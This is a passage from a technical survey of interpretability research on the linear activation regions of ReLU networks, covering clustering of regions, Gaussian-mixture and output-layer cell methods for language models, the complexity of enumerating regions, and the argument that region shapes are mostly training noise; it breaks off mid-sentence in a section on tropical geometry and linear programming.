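Two distant clusters can also share a meaning, and the clusters alone don't show what connects them. Black and colleagues suggest looking at what the later layers do. Two very different pictures of cats start far apart, but the affine maps on their regions can bring them close together in a later space. Black and colleagues call this convergence, and they call the reverse, when a network moves nearby inputs apart, divergence. Convergence describes what the two regions have in common by where the network sends them, but it doesn't identify which part of the computation they share.

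In the discussion, Sharkey called this one of the main questions to answer before polytopes can be useful. He said a group of regions may have one meaning at one level of description, while that meaning is itself a combination of features that clustering cannot separate. He proposed looking instead for directions in the space of activation patterns. Since a pattern can cover several layers, such a direction would represent a set of units across the network that tend to switch together. If two directions used different units, one could understand the network by adding them up, but he strongly expected them to interact and did not know how to deal with that.

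### Boundaries between classes

If boundaries help separate features, there should be more of them between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1. They measured region density by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' patterns by the ordinary distance between their activation vectors. The division is necessary because images of different classes also tend to lie further apart.

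The density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. A t-test gave t = −14.7 and a p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶, but the difference is small, and the plot's axis starts at 80%. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so the p-value overstates the certainty if the same images occur in many pairs. The difference grew in layers closer to the output, where the activations carry more information about the class, and it was absent in an untrained network. This is the clearest sign in the paper that training affects where the boundaries lie.

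They also moved from one image's activation vector to another's and estimated the density along the way. At an early layer, the density was highest in the middle, where the label changed several times, although they call the trend relatively weak. In later layers, the density decreased along the path and the curve flattened, which they take to mean that the regions match the classes better. Because they treat both a peak and its absence as support for the proposal, this measurement is a less useful test than the comparison of pairs.

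### Scaling the activations

Black and colleagues expected region boundaries to show how far an activation vector can be scaled before its meaning changes. They hypothesized that the predicted class would tend to change where the scaled vector crosses many boundaries, and they tested this with vectors from an early layer of InceptionV1.

The density peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin. This peak also appeared for directions made of random noise, but not in untrained networks. When they scaled the vectors up, the density fell, but the predicted class still changed many times. They conclude that the prediction is only partly supported, and suggest that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

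A decision boundary can run through the interior of a region, which makes the class changes at low density less surprising. In the three-unit network with threshold ½, scaling (0.1, 0.1) up to (0.3, 0.3) raises the output from 0.2 to 0.6 and changes the class, even though no unit switches. A vector scaled far enough from the origin enters an unbounded region and stays in it. The class scores then change at constant rates, and one can still overtake another.

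Black and colleagues are "not sure" whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They write that looking at regions may add little if networks mostly represent features linearly. Sharkey said they had no plans to release their code because much of it relied on internal infrastructure. Without the code, the experiments are harder to repeat.

### Fitted regions in language models

Directions are still the usual unit of interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) centres its feature-extraction chapter on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. None of the survey's section headings mentions activation regions.

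Some researchers have returned to regions of a different kind. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to a language model's activations. Each Gaussian has a centre μ and a matrix W whose ten columns give the main directions of variation around that centre. An activation that belongs to it has the form

μ + Wz + noise,

where the ten numbers in z describe its position relative to the centre. They fitted mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 Gaussians to 100 million activations at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

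This resembles the earlier proposal in that each region has its own directions. But unlike activation regions, these regions overlap, and an activation belongs to each to some degree. They also depend only on where activations occur, not on what the later layers do with them. If we replaced all the later layers, every activation region could change while the Gaussians stayed the same. The model need not be even approximately affine within one of these regions.

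The Gaussians vary in breadth. One narrow Gaussian covers the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from committees and historic registers. A broad one covers film and book genres. Larger concepts such as emotions span several neighbouring Gaussians. Shafran and colleagues asked a language model how many of the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 Gaussians shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the Gaussians, and all three did for 20%.

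To compare their method with sparse autoencoders, they took 50 activations for each method and calculated how much of each decomposition consisted of interpretable parts, weighted by size. The result was 96% for the mixtures and 29% for the autoencoders. However, the criteria differed. Graduate students judged whether the activations nearest to a position within a Gaussian had a concept in common, while a language model judged whether an existing description of an autoencoder feature fitted the text. The measure also does not account for how accurately either method reproduces the activation.

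A public benchmark gives a fairer comparison. It tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a certain variable, such as a city's continent, so that replacing this part changes the model's answer to match. In a multiple-choice task, the variable is the position of the correct option. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Gaussian mixture | DBM | DAS |
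|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
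| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions of greatest variation, while DBM and DAS are supervised methods that learn from labelled examples where a model encodes a variable. The Gaussian mixture beat the sparse autoencoder on all eight tasks, DBM on five and DAS on two. Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixture to the benchmark's training examples, which gave it an advantage over any autoencoder trained on general text. They also used labelled examples to choose which parts of the mixture to replace, as the benchmark does for autoencoders.

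On Gemma, using only the centres hardly affected the results for continent, language and country, but cut accuracy on the multiple-choice task from 80% to 39%. Knowing an activation's region was therefore enough for the facts about places, whereas the position of the correct option depended on where in the region the activation lay.

They also steered the models by moving an activation part of the way towards a centre. A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. On Gemma, this method's median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders, and on Llama it was about a third higher, except at one of the two layers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods. There is good evidence that local descriptions of activations are useful, but it does not concern the regions that a network's own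 units create.

### Cells of the output layer

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) defines regions using the model's weights. The last layer gives each token j in the vocabulary a score wⱼ·h + bⱼ, where h is the final activation vector. The vectors for which a given token has the highest score form a convex cell. The paper defines a concept as one such cell, and a category such as "pet" as a union of cells.

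The cells are the linear regions of maxⱼ(wⱼ·h + bⱼ), a tropical polynomial with real exponents and one term per token. Ma and Wolfinger describe them by giving each token a centre c = w/2 and a weight ν = b + ‖w‖²/4. A vector h belongs to the token with the smallest value of ‖h − c‖² − ν. This expands to ‖h‖² minus the token's score, so the token with the smallest value has the highest score. Such a division of space is called a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram.

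These cells are exact even in a model with smooth activation functions, because the last layer is affine. They differ from activation regions because no hidden unit switches at their boundaries. There is at most one cell per token, so they can be listed, which is rarely possible for activation regions.

Ma and Wolfinger tested the definition by measuring how well a linear classifier could separate animals from plants using the centres and weights of their cells. In the language model Phi-2, the error rate was 11.1%, compared with 12.1% and 14.5% for two earlier definitions of a concept, but it varied by about five percentage points between runs. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the earlier definitions did better, with 8.7% against 10.8%. When they mixed the two categories at random, the error rate was close to 50%, so the separation is not due to chance.

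They also use the weights to find hierarchies, such as "animal" above "dog". Their dominance score for token j over token k is νⱼ − νₖ − ‖cⱼ − cₖ‖². They state that a positive dominance score puts the cell of k inside the cell of j, but this cannot be right, because the cells don't overlap. For example, if activations are one-dimensional and two tokens have scores 3h and h, the first token dominates the second, but the second still has a cell, h < 0. A positive dominance score shows only that token j scores higher than token k at the centre of k. In practice, the dominance score did well for animals and plants, with accuracies between 73% and 92%, but for words about cognition it reached only 59% in Phi-2 and 45% in the smaller Pythia-70M.

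For hidden layers, Ma and Wolfinger label a region with the token that the model would predict from there if each position could attend only to itself. They treat the influence of other tokens as a shift from one region to another. Because most current models use smooth activation functions, Ma and Wolfinger rely on a ReLU network that closely approximates the model on a given dataset. Even in an exact ReLU network, however, the region does not determine the label. One linear region can contain activation vectors with different labels, just as a decision boundary can run through a region of the three-unit network.

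In one test of the resulting method, the Geometric Lens, the prompt says that Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and then asks for the city where the Louvre is. The models usually answered with one of the two irrelevant cities. Reading the prediction at layer 20 with the Geometric Lens recovered the correct city in 6% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the city. It did better than two other ways of reading hidden layers in eleven of twelve comparisons and tied with one of them in the twelfth. But the method only runs the remaining layers with attention restricted and never computes a region, so its success doesn't show that linear regions are good units of interpretation.

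Ma and Wolfinger contrast their approach with work in tropical geometry, including recent accounts of attention. They write that counting regions to measure what a network can express "does not by itself yield interpretability". The bounds on region counts support this, since they hold regardless of what a network has learned.

### Polytopes from random concepts

In research on concepts, "polytope" often means something other than a linear region. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarizes work by Park and colleagues, who represent a category such as "animal" by the convex hull of the vectors for its members. They found that this polytope is typically a simplex. Its corners are concepts, and its faces are unrelated to units switching on or off. Black and colleagues note that Elhage and colleagues use the word in yet another way, for arrangements of feature directions in a model's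 weights.

Ma and Wolfinger report that Golechha and colleagues (2025) found the structures described by Park and colleagues even in random sets of concepts with no common meaning. This happens because, in a space of 2,000 dimensions, any 50 vectors in general position are the corners of a simplex, just as any three points that are not on a line are the corners of a triangle. Random vectors in such a space are also nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. A simplex with nearly perpendicular directions is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, unless random concepts give a different result.

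The warning concerns another kind of polytope, but a ReLU network with random weights also has activation regions, so findings about these regions need a similar comparison with an untrained network. Black and colleagues did not find the difference in density within and between classes in an untrained network. Their clusters of activation patterns have not yet been tested this way.

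## How many regions a network has and whether they can be listed

Explaining a network region by region requires finding the regions first. In the LessWrong essay *On polytopes*, a mathematician whose graduate work was closely related to tropical geometry considers this hopeless for realistic networks. The mathematician calls the essay "slightly ranty" and is surprised that interest in polytopes (activation regions) keeps coming back.

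### Why any list is too long

The essayist's first argument uses only a layer that applies ReLU to each of d numbers. Two input vectors lie in the same activation region exactly when their entries have the same signs, so there are 2ᵈ regions. Any algorithm that lists them needs at least one step per region, which means at least 1,024 steps for ten inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit.

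Other layers are usually no better, since any layer with at least d units in general position has at least 2ᵈ regions. But a narrow first layer can help, so the essayist's claim that nothing short of making the network fully linear would help is too strong. If the first hidden layer has only ten units, the network's output depends on the image only through ten weighted sums of pixels, so d is effectively 10 rather than 784.

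A long list can also have a short description. All 2ᵈ regions in the essayist's example follow from one rule, which is that each entry is kept if it is positive and replaced by 0 otherwise. So the argument rules out reading a network as a table of regions, but not describing the regions in some more compact way. (The weights are already such a description, but they are what the researcher is trying to explain.)

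### The algorithm of Balestriero and LeCun

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, give an algorithm that lists every activation region. For one hidden layer it works as follows:

1. Start with the whole input space as the only region.
2. Take the next unit and check, for each region found so far, whether the unit's boundary passes through it.
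3. If it does, split the region in two. If not, leave it whole.
4. Repeat until no units are left.

Each check is a linear program, a standard problem about linear inequalities that computers solve quickly. For a deeper network, the method repeats the search inside each region of the earlier layers.

The algorithm saves time because it drops impossible on/off patterns early. For the three-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1), it makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, only one fewer than checking all eight patterns. But for 30 units in general position and two inputs, it finds all 466 regions with 4,525 checks, while checking every pattern would take about a billion.

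Adding a unit never reduces the number of regions, so a layer with n units and R regions needs at most nR checks. In this sense, the running time is linear in the number of regions. Balestriero and LeCun claim that it is also linear in the input dimension, but the essayist finds this misleading because the number of regions is exponential in the dimension.

The charge is partly fair. Balestriero and LeCun do mention the number of regions in their abstract, and time per item is a sensible way to judge an algorithm that produces a list. However, they contrast their method with random sampling, which they say requires computation exponential in the input dimension. The total computation for their own method is also exponential, for the reason the essayist gives. They also state the linear rate without deriving it, although the usual methods for linear programs slow down more than proportionally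 as variables are added.

Their experiments compare the two methods on single layers with random weights, giving both the same amount of time. With two inputs and 256 units, sampling found 96% of the regions that the algorithm listed. With eight inputs and 128 units, it found 35% of the 386,566 regions. Sampling finds large regions easily but misses small ones. Charisopoulos and Maragos had proposed random sampling in 2018 to avoid the computation that exact counting requires, but these results show that it can miss most of the regions.

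Balestriero and LeCun's counts are puzzling. They report 631 regions for a network with two inputs and 256 units, but 256 lines in general position cut the plane into 32,897. Perhaps they searched only a bounded part of the plane, though they don't mention doing so.

### Counting without listing

Regions can sometimes be counted without being listed, but counting them is still intractable in general. Stargalla and colleagues show that it is #P-hard for all six definitions of a region, even with one hidden layer. A fast method for counting regions would therefore also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula, which almost no computer scientist believes is possible.

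The binomial formula gives the number of regions directly when a network's units are in general position, but counting can be hard when they are not. For example, the states of the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₃) and ReLU(x₁ − x₃) depend only on the order of the three inputs, so there are six regions instead of eight. With many inputs and units for only some of the pairs, the number of regions depends on how those pairs are connected, and counting the regions is as hard as a known hard problem about graphs.

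With a second hidden layer, deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-complete under four of the six definitions, those that depend only on the function the network computes. This makes it as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. Under the other two definitions, which depend on the units' states, the question is trivial because a single first-layer unit with a nonzero weight creates two regions.

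The proof turns a formula into a network. Consider "not x₁, and x₁ or x₂", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its only solution is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. The network is

ReLU(⅓ − D − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)),

where D adds up how far each input is from the nearer of 0 and 1. Each inner ReLU equals 1 at the true/false combinations that violate its part of the formula, and 0 at the others. At (0, 1) all the subtracted terms vanish and the output is ⅓. Away from that point the output soon falls to 0 and stays there. For a formula with no solution, the same construction gives a network that is 0 everywhere, with one linear region.

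A variant with three hidden layers shows that even approximating the number of regions is hard. Stargalla and colleagues construct the network so that each solution of the formula creates exactly 2ⁿ regions, where n is the number of inputs. A formula with no solution gives one region and any other formula gives at least 2ⁿ + 1, so even a very rough estimate would reveal whether the formula has a solution.

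Deciding whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. For networks with one hidden layer, a fast method groups the units that switch along the same boundary and checks whether their bends cancel.

Time limits the counting of regions more than memory does. Stargalla and colleagues show that, for three of the definitions, a program can count the regions with a moderate amount of memory. But under a standard assumption about how hard logical formulas are to solve, the time needed to count function-based regions must grow exponentially with the number of inputs in networks with two or more hidden layers.

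All of this concerns the worst case. Networks built from logical formulas are not typical, and a trained network could be easier to analyse.

### The average number of regions

The worst-case bounds allow the number of regions to grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick prove that random networks have far fewer on average. For a network with N units and d inputs, where N is at least d, the average number of activation regions in a sufficiently large cube is at most the cube's volume times

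(T·N)ᵈ / d!

The constant T depends on how steep the preactivations typically are and on how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula, but it can affect T. The theorem excludes networks that reuse weights in several places, such as convolutional networks, but Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

With a single input, a region ends where some unit's preactivation crosses zero. For one unit to create many regions, its preactivation must cross zero many times, so it has to either swing over a wide range or make small swings around zero. Neither is likely with random weights. Each unit therefore adds only a few boundaries to an input interval of fixed length, and the number of regions is roughly proportional to the number of units, N. With d inputs, the same reasoning gives Nᵈ.

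Training could in principle move the number of regions far from its value at random initialization. Hanin and Rolnick tested this on networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, which they trained to memorize random labels for random points. The worst-case bound for networks of this size is about 148 million regions. The average-case estimate is N²/2, where N is the number of units, which gives 4,608. The networks started close to that estimate, and memorization increased the number of regions only by a small factor.

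The exponent in the theorem's bound is the number of inputs and does not depend on depth, which makes listing the regions more feasible for networks with few inputs. Leaving out T, a network with 10,000 units and two inputs has about 10,000²/2 = 50 million regions, which a computer can list. With 784 inputs, the same estimate is 10,000⁷⁸⁴/784!, or about 10¹²⁰⁵. This estimate comes from an upper bound and could be far too high, but the exact number for a single hidden layer in general position is about 10¹¹⁹². A computer listing a billion regions per second since the Big Bang would have listed fewer than 10²⁷.

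### What exact software manages

Tropical software works with the polynomials f and g instead of the on/off patterns. In *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (a retitled version of their earlier paper), Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024) describe how their library finds linear regions. It computes the regions of f and of g, intersects every region of f with every region of g, and subtracts the affine functions. It then joins pieces that have the same affine function and share a wall. Pieces that touch only at a corner stay separate.

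The last step makes the output more informative than a list of activation regions, but it requires a lot of computation. If f has s terms and g has t, there are up to st intersections, and the program may have to compare each with every other, so Lezeau and colleagues give an upper bound of (st)² checks. For the three-unit network, this bound is 64. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, half with positive output weights and half with negative ones, f and g can each have 1,276 terms. The bound is then about 2.7 trillion checks for a network with at most 5,051 regions. A second version of the algorithm avoids expanding f and g by subdividing the input space layer by layer, much as Balestriero and LeCun do.

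Researchers have computed every region only for tiny networks. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, used a tree search to count the regions of random networks with three to six layers of four to six units. Their method also handles skip connections, which add a layer's output to the input of a later layer. The average counts ranged from 42 to 207. For six layers of five units, the average was 118 without skip connections and 207 with them. Networks with skip connections had more regions at every size tested. None of the networks had been trained, so a higher count need not mean that a network has learned more.

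For larger networks, Joyce and Verschelde recorded only the regions that contain training images, then checked how many test images were in those regions. The table gives averages over 50 networks without skip connections.

| Images | Test images | 4 layers of 8 units | 3 layers of 16 units | 3 layers of 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 9,970 | 9,349 | 3,201 |
| House numbers | 26,032 | 24,983 | 12,533 | 175 |
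| CIFAR-10, in grey | 10,000 | 9,125 | 2,437 | 7 |

Recording the occupied regions is easy, because there cannot be more of them than images. But even in networks with only 96 units, almost no CIFAR-10 test image shares a region with any of the 50,000 training images, so a list of known regions would be almost no use for explaining new images. These networks had an accuracy of only 39%, and more capable ones would have many more units.

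### What stays cheap

Finding the affine function at a given input takes little more computation than running the network. One forward pass gives the on/off pattern, which determines the affine function and the half-spaces whose intersection is the region around the input. Solving one linear program per unit then shows which half-spaces contribute a wall to the region.

The essayist objects that even a single region is too complicated to understand fully, which is true of its corners. A cube in 784 dimensions, for example, has 1,568 walls but about 10²³⁶ corners. A researcher can therefore test whether an input is in a region, or find the wall nearest to that input, but cannot list all the corners.

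Along a line, the regions are intervals. On the line y = ¼, the three-unit network outputs ¼ up to x = 0, then x + ¼ up to x = ¾, and then 1. Hanin and Rolnick find such intervals by adding the units one at a time, from the first layer to the last. They keep the affine functions that hold on each interval, and split an interval if the new unit's preactivation has opposite signs at its two ends. For a 96-unit network trained on handwritten digits, they counted the intervals along lines through the origin and a training image. The count stayed near 96 throughout training, even when they randomized some of the labels.

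The method also works on a plane through the input space, where the pieces are polygons. A new unit cuts a polygon if the unit's input has different signs at different corners. On planes through the origin and two training images, the number of polygons for a network of N units began near N²/2 and changed little over 20 rounds of training. By the same estimate, a network with 10,000 units has about 10,000 intervals on a line, 50 million polygons on a plane, and 170 billion pieces in a three-dimensional slice.

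## Whether the shape of a single region carries information

Even when listing every region is infeasible, finding the walls around one input takes little compute, so a researcher could study the region around an interesting input in detail. *On polytopes* also argues against this, describing the regions as "to leading order, a geometric form of noise".

### The noise argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

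1. A trained network approximates a target function, such as the correct labelling of images.
2. Many placements of the region boundaries approximate this target equally well.
3. Training picks one of these placements largely by chance.
4. The exact shape of a region therefore reveals little about what the network has learned.

The essayist gives the example of a drawing program that can only draw straight lines. To draw y = sin x between 0 and π, the user picks values of x at random, computes the heights and joins the points. The result looks like a sine curve, but the lengths of its pieces depend on the random picks, so studying them is mostly studying noise. The essayist says that real ReLU networks that learn this curve are about as random, that the choice of training data adds more randomness, and that high dimensions surely make the problem much worse.

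Randomly picked points don't quite fit the premise that the placements are equally good, because some gaps will be much wider than others and the error across a gap grows roughly with the square of its width. Reducing this error could push training to narrow the widest gaps, which would make the lengths less random.

A sharper example, which is not in the essay, avoids this problem. The target is 4x² for x between 0 and 1. Its tangent at a point a is the line 8ax − 4a², which lies below the target by exactly 4(x − a)². We can approximate the target by the largest of five tangents or by the largest of four others:

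A(x) = max(0, 2x − 1/4, 4x − 1, 6x − 9/4, 8x − 4),
B(x) = max(x − 1/16, 3x − 9/16, 5x − 25/16, 7x − 49/16).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Touches the target at | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 |
| Breakpoints | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |
| Linear regions | 5 | 4 |
| Newton polytope | segment from 0 to 8 | segment from 1 to 7 |
| Largest error | 1/16 | 1/16 |

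In both cases, every input is within 1/8 of a point where a tangent touches the target, so the largest error is 4 · (1/8)² = 1/16. But A and B share no slopes or breakpoints. Sliding all of A's touching points to the right by the same amount, up to 1/8, gives infinitely many approximations between A and B with the same largest error. When the shift reaches 1/8, the last region leaves the interval and A becomes B. Finding B inside a trained network would therefore not show that anything special happens to the target at x = 1/4.

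Throughout the family, the inner regions are 1/4 wide, and the slope rises by 2 at each breakpoint and stays within 1 of the target's slope, 8x. The width depends on the target's curvature and the size of the error, so averages over many regions can still be informative. The slope on a region also shows roughly how the target behaves there. The noise argument therefore counts against reading meaning into a region's outline, but not against interpreting its affine map. It only slightly weakens the proposal of Black and colleagues, which uses groups of regions as its unit.

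The argument is also weaker when the target itself has corners, because the position of the boundaries is then part of what the network has to learn. Income tax, for example, is often a piecewise linear function of income, and a network that learned it exactly would have to bend at the thresholds between tax bands. Similarly, any network with one hidden layer that exactly reproduces the three-unit network needs units that switch along the same three lines, and any extra units would have to cancel out.

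### What training does to the regions

Since a network's initial weights are random, so are its initial regions. If training changed the regions little, their final shapes would be largely accidental. In the experiments of Hanin and Rolnick, the number of regions changed little during training and did not depend strongly on the scale of the initial weights. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) takes their results to mean that gradient descent has difficulty creating new regions. It describes how to initialize a network with d layers of four units so that it starts with 2ᵈ regions. The number of regions can therefore depend on how a researcher initializes the network as well as on the data.

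However, the boundaries can move without changing the number of regions. In the 4x² example, every boundary can move by almost 1/8.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) measures shape more directly, by counting the faces of each region. Regions had far fewer faces than the worst case allows, both at initialization and after gradient descent. This held for different initialization methods, depths and biases, and in simulations with high-dimensional inputs. During training, the number of regions grew but the regions stayed simple. Because untrained networks also have simple regions, a region's simplicity is not evidence of learning, though the paper interprets it as an implicit bias that suggests what simple solutions a network learns. The result fits the noise argument, but counting faces is a crude test because faces can move and turn without changing their number.

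There is also a plausible way for chance to decide the outcome. According to *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* (2020), the sudden jumps in the ReLU's gradient divide the space of possible weights into regions, each with its own local optimum. Randomness in training leads the network into one of these regions, where it stays. Some hidden units get stuck in one state, and others compensate for them.

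Chance in training affects a network's predictions as well as the placement of its boundaries. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists sources of randomness including the initial weights, the order of the training examples and parallel computation on graphics processors. It notes that two networks with similar accuracy may compute different functions. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) warns that retrained copies of a model can be equally accurate on average and still differ greatly on individual examples. In extreme cases, their predictions differ by as much as the size of the predictions themselves. The noise argument treats the trained networks as approximations of one target, but where their predictions differ this much, some must be poor approximations.

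### Agreement between training runs

One way to tell which features of a network are noise is to train it several times and see which ones recur. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, did this for class regions, the sets of inputs that receive the same label. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They then picked three random training images and chose 2,500 points on the plane through them. Their reproducibility score is the share of these points to which two networks assign the same label, averaged over 500 such planes.

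The table gives percentage scores for three training methods. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are standard methods, and SAM is a modification that favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 95.3 |
| VGG | 81.2 | 80.9 | 84.2 | 93.1 |
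| MLPMixer | 67.8 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 82.0 |
| ViT | 69.6 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.5 |

Two networks that chose labels at random, independently and from ten equally common classes, would agree on 10% of the points. The layout of the class regions is therefore far from random, and wide convolutional networks reproduced it best. Accurate networks should show some of this agreement anyway, because they give the same labels near the three training images.

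However, agreement between seeds alone would not show that a region's shape reflects what the network learned from the images. On one of the planes, ViT and MLPMixer, which have no convolutions, consistently had a region labelled "automobile" that the convolutional networks lacked, so that region seems to depend on the architecture.

Class regions can also be noisy. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on data with 20% of the labels wrong. When the network was just wide enough to fit its training data, the class regions broke up into many small fragments that differed from run to run. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer fragments, and their regions varied less between runs.

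None of this tests the noise argument directly, because one class region can contain many activation regions. Suppose we turn A and B into classifiers by asking whether the output exceeds 2. A's classification changes at x ≈ 0.708 and B's at x = 0.7125, so they agree on about 99.6% of the interval, but they share no breakpoints. High agreement between class regions is therefore compatible with activation regions whose shapes are due entirely to chance.

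No published study seems to compare the shapes of activation regions across random seeds. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) repeated each of its experiments on region counts ten times, but only to reduce random variation. A direct test could train one architecture from many seeds and compare the regions around the same test image, with untrained networks as a baseline. Units in different networks don't correspond to each other, so comparing activation patterns would be meaningless. But all the regions lie in the same input space, so one can compare the distances and directions of their walls.

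In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026), 50 "student" networks with different seeds learn to imitate a "teacher" network with known weights from 10,000 random inputs. A test of boundary placement would be especially informative in this setting because it could show whether the students' boundaries match the teacher's or only each other's. Without such a test, the evidence that training places boundaries by chance is indirect.

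### Whether tropical geometry is the wrong tool

The essayist also objects more generally that applying tropical geometry to neural networks is "a total type mismatch", because tropical geometry analyses how polynomials and their solution sets behave asymptotically. The essayist considers piecewise linearity incidental to machine learning, and gives two further reasons in the discussion below the essay. The first is that algebraic geometry, including tropical geometry, deals badly with deep compositions of functions, especially approximate ones. The second is that it has no natural use for a statement such as "this polynomial has degree approximately 5", where the true degree might be 4 or 6 and the difference hardly matters.

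Exact composition seems the lesser problem. One commenter replied that a typical course includes little on composing functions, but that they knew of no fundamental obstruction. The layer rule of Zhang and colleagues and the layer-by-layer algorithm of Lezeau and colleagues already handle networks of any depth, so depth mainly adds computation. Approximate composition is harder because later layers can amplify an early layer's error. For example, the error bound that Misiakos and colleagues proved for compression covers only one hidden layer.

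The objection about approximate degree is partly right. The degree of a tropical polynomial in one variable is its largest slope, so A has degree 8 and B has degree 7, although they approximate 4x² equally well. Adding 1000x − 995.99 to the terms in A's maximum changes A by at most 0.01 between 0 and 1, but raises its degree to 1,000. Two functions that are close on the data can therefore have very different Newton polytopes.

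If we allow real exponents, a tropical polynomial can have degree 5.02, and small changes to its slopes and constants produce small changes in the function on any bounded set of inputs. If two tropical polynomials stay within a fixed distance of each other on the whole input space, they have the same Newton polytope, because the outermost slopes determine how fast the functions grow far from the origin. But a network's data occupy only a bounded part of that space, and the Newton polytope can depend on terms that matter only outside it. This supports the essayist's view of tropical geometry as a theory of asymptotic behaviour.

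The commenters offered examples from other parts of algebraic geometry. David Holmes, who said he didn't know the tropical world very well, mentioned Faltings's theorem, which implies that a smooth plane curve with rational coefficients has only finitely many rational points if its degree is at least 4. For this theorem, it doesn't matter whether the degree is 4, 5 or 6. Even so, Holmes agreed that "degree approximately 5" feels quite unnatural.

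Another commenter pointed to the Weil conjectures, which estimate how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. An elliptic curve over the system with 101 elements must have between 82 and 122 points. But the estimate relies on an exact equation with an exact degree, so it does not help with a function that we know only approximately.

The same commenter suggested that writing a network as a difference of two convex functions might help, because convex functions are easier to analyse. The suggestion is sensible, but even the smallest such pair is not always unique.

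A probabilistic version of the theory looks more promising. The commenter proposed a probability distribution over piecewise linear functions that gives more weight to those that fit the data better. For 4x², such a distribution could cover A, B and the functions between them. It would leave the exact breakpoints uncertain but determine the approximate slope at each input. This version is consistent with the noise argument because it describes what remains after the noise is averaged out.

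Finally, the commenter called the essayist's verdict overconfident and argued that only an expert who had researched the matter deeply could settle it. That is fair, but it gives no reason to expect success. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026), one example of expert work, uses algebraic geometry to study networks without biases, including the polynomial relations among the linear maps of different activation patterns. Together with the theorems on depth, such work shows that networks pose real mathematical problems for geometers. However, it concerns exact relations, not which features of a region training would reproduce.

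### The test of linear programming

The essayist would be "a little more sympathetic" if tropical geometry had ever been useful in linear programming, "either in proving something or at least in reconceptualizing something". Holmes replied with a link to a paper on the subject.

A linear program is the problem of minimizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Interior point methods solve it by following a curve, the central path, through the interior of the set of allowed points. A log-barrier method adds a penalty that grows without limit near the edges of this set. To minimize x subject to x ≥ 0, for example, it minimizes x − μ·log x, which is smallest at x = μ. As μ shrinks to 0, this point moves towards the solution. The method takes straight steps that stay close to the path.

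The best known bound on the number of steps depends on how many digits the input numbers have. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if it runs in polynomial time and the number of arithmetic operations it performs is at most a polynomial in the number of input numbers, however many digits they have. Whether linear programming has such an algorithm is a famous open problem. Allamigeon, Benchimol and colleagues (2017), in *Log-barrier interior point methods are not strongly polynomial*, ruled out a large class of log-barrier methods.

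They constructed linear programs with 2r variables and 3r + 1 constraints that depend on a large number t. For r = 2, the task is to minimize x₁ subject to

x₁ ≤ t², x₂ ≤ t, x₃ ≤ t·x₁, x₃ ≤ t·x₂, x₄ ≤ √t·(x₁ + x₂),

with x₃ and x₄ not negative. Now replace each variable by its logarithm to base t, written u₁ to u₄. Products become sums. For large t, sums become maxima, because the larger number dominates. With t = 1,000, for instance, the logarithm of t² + t is 2.0001. In the limit, the constraints are

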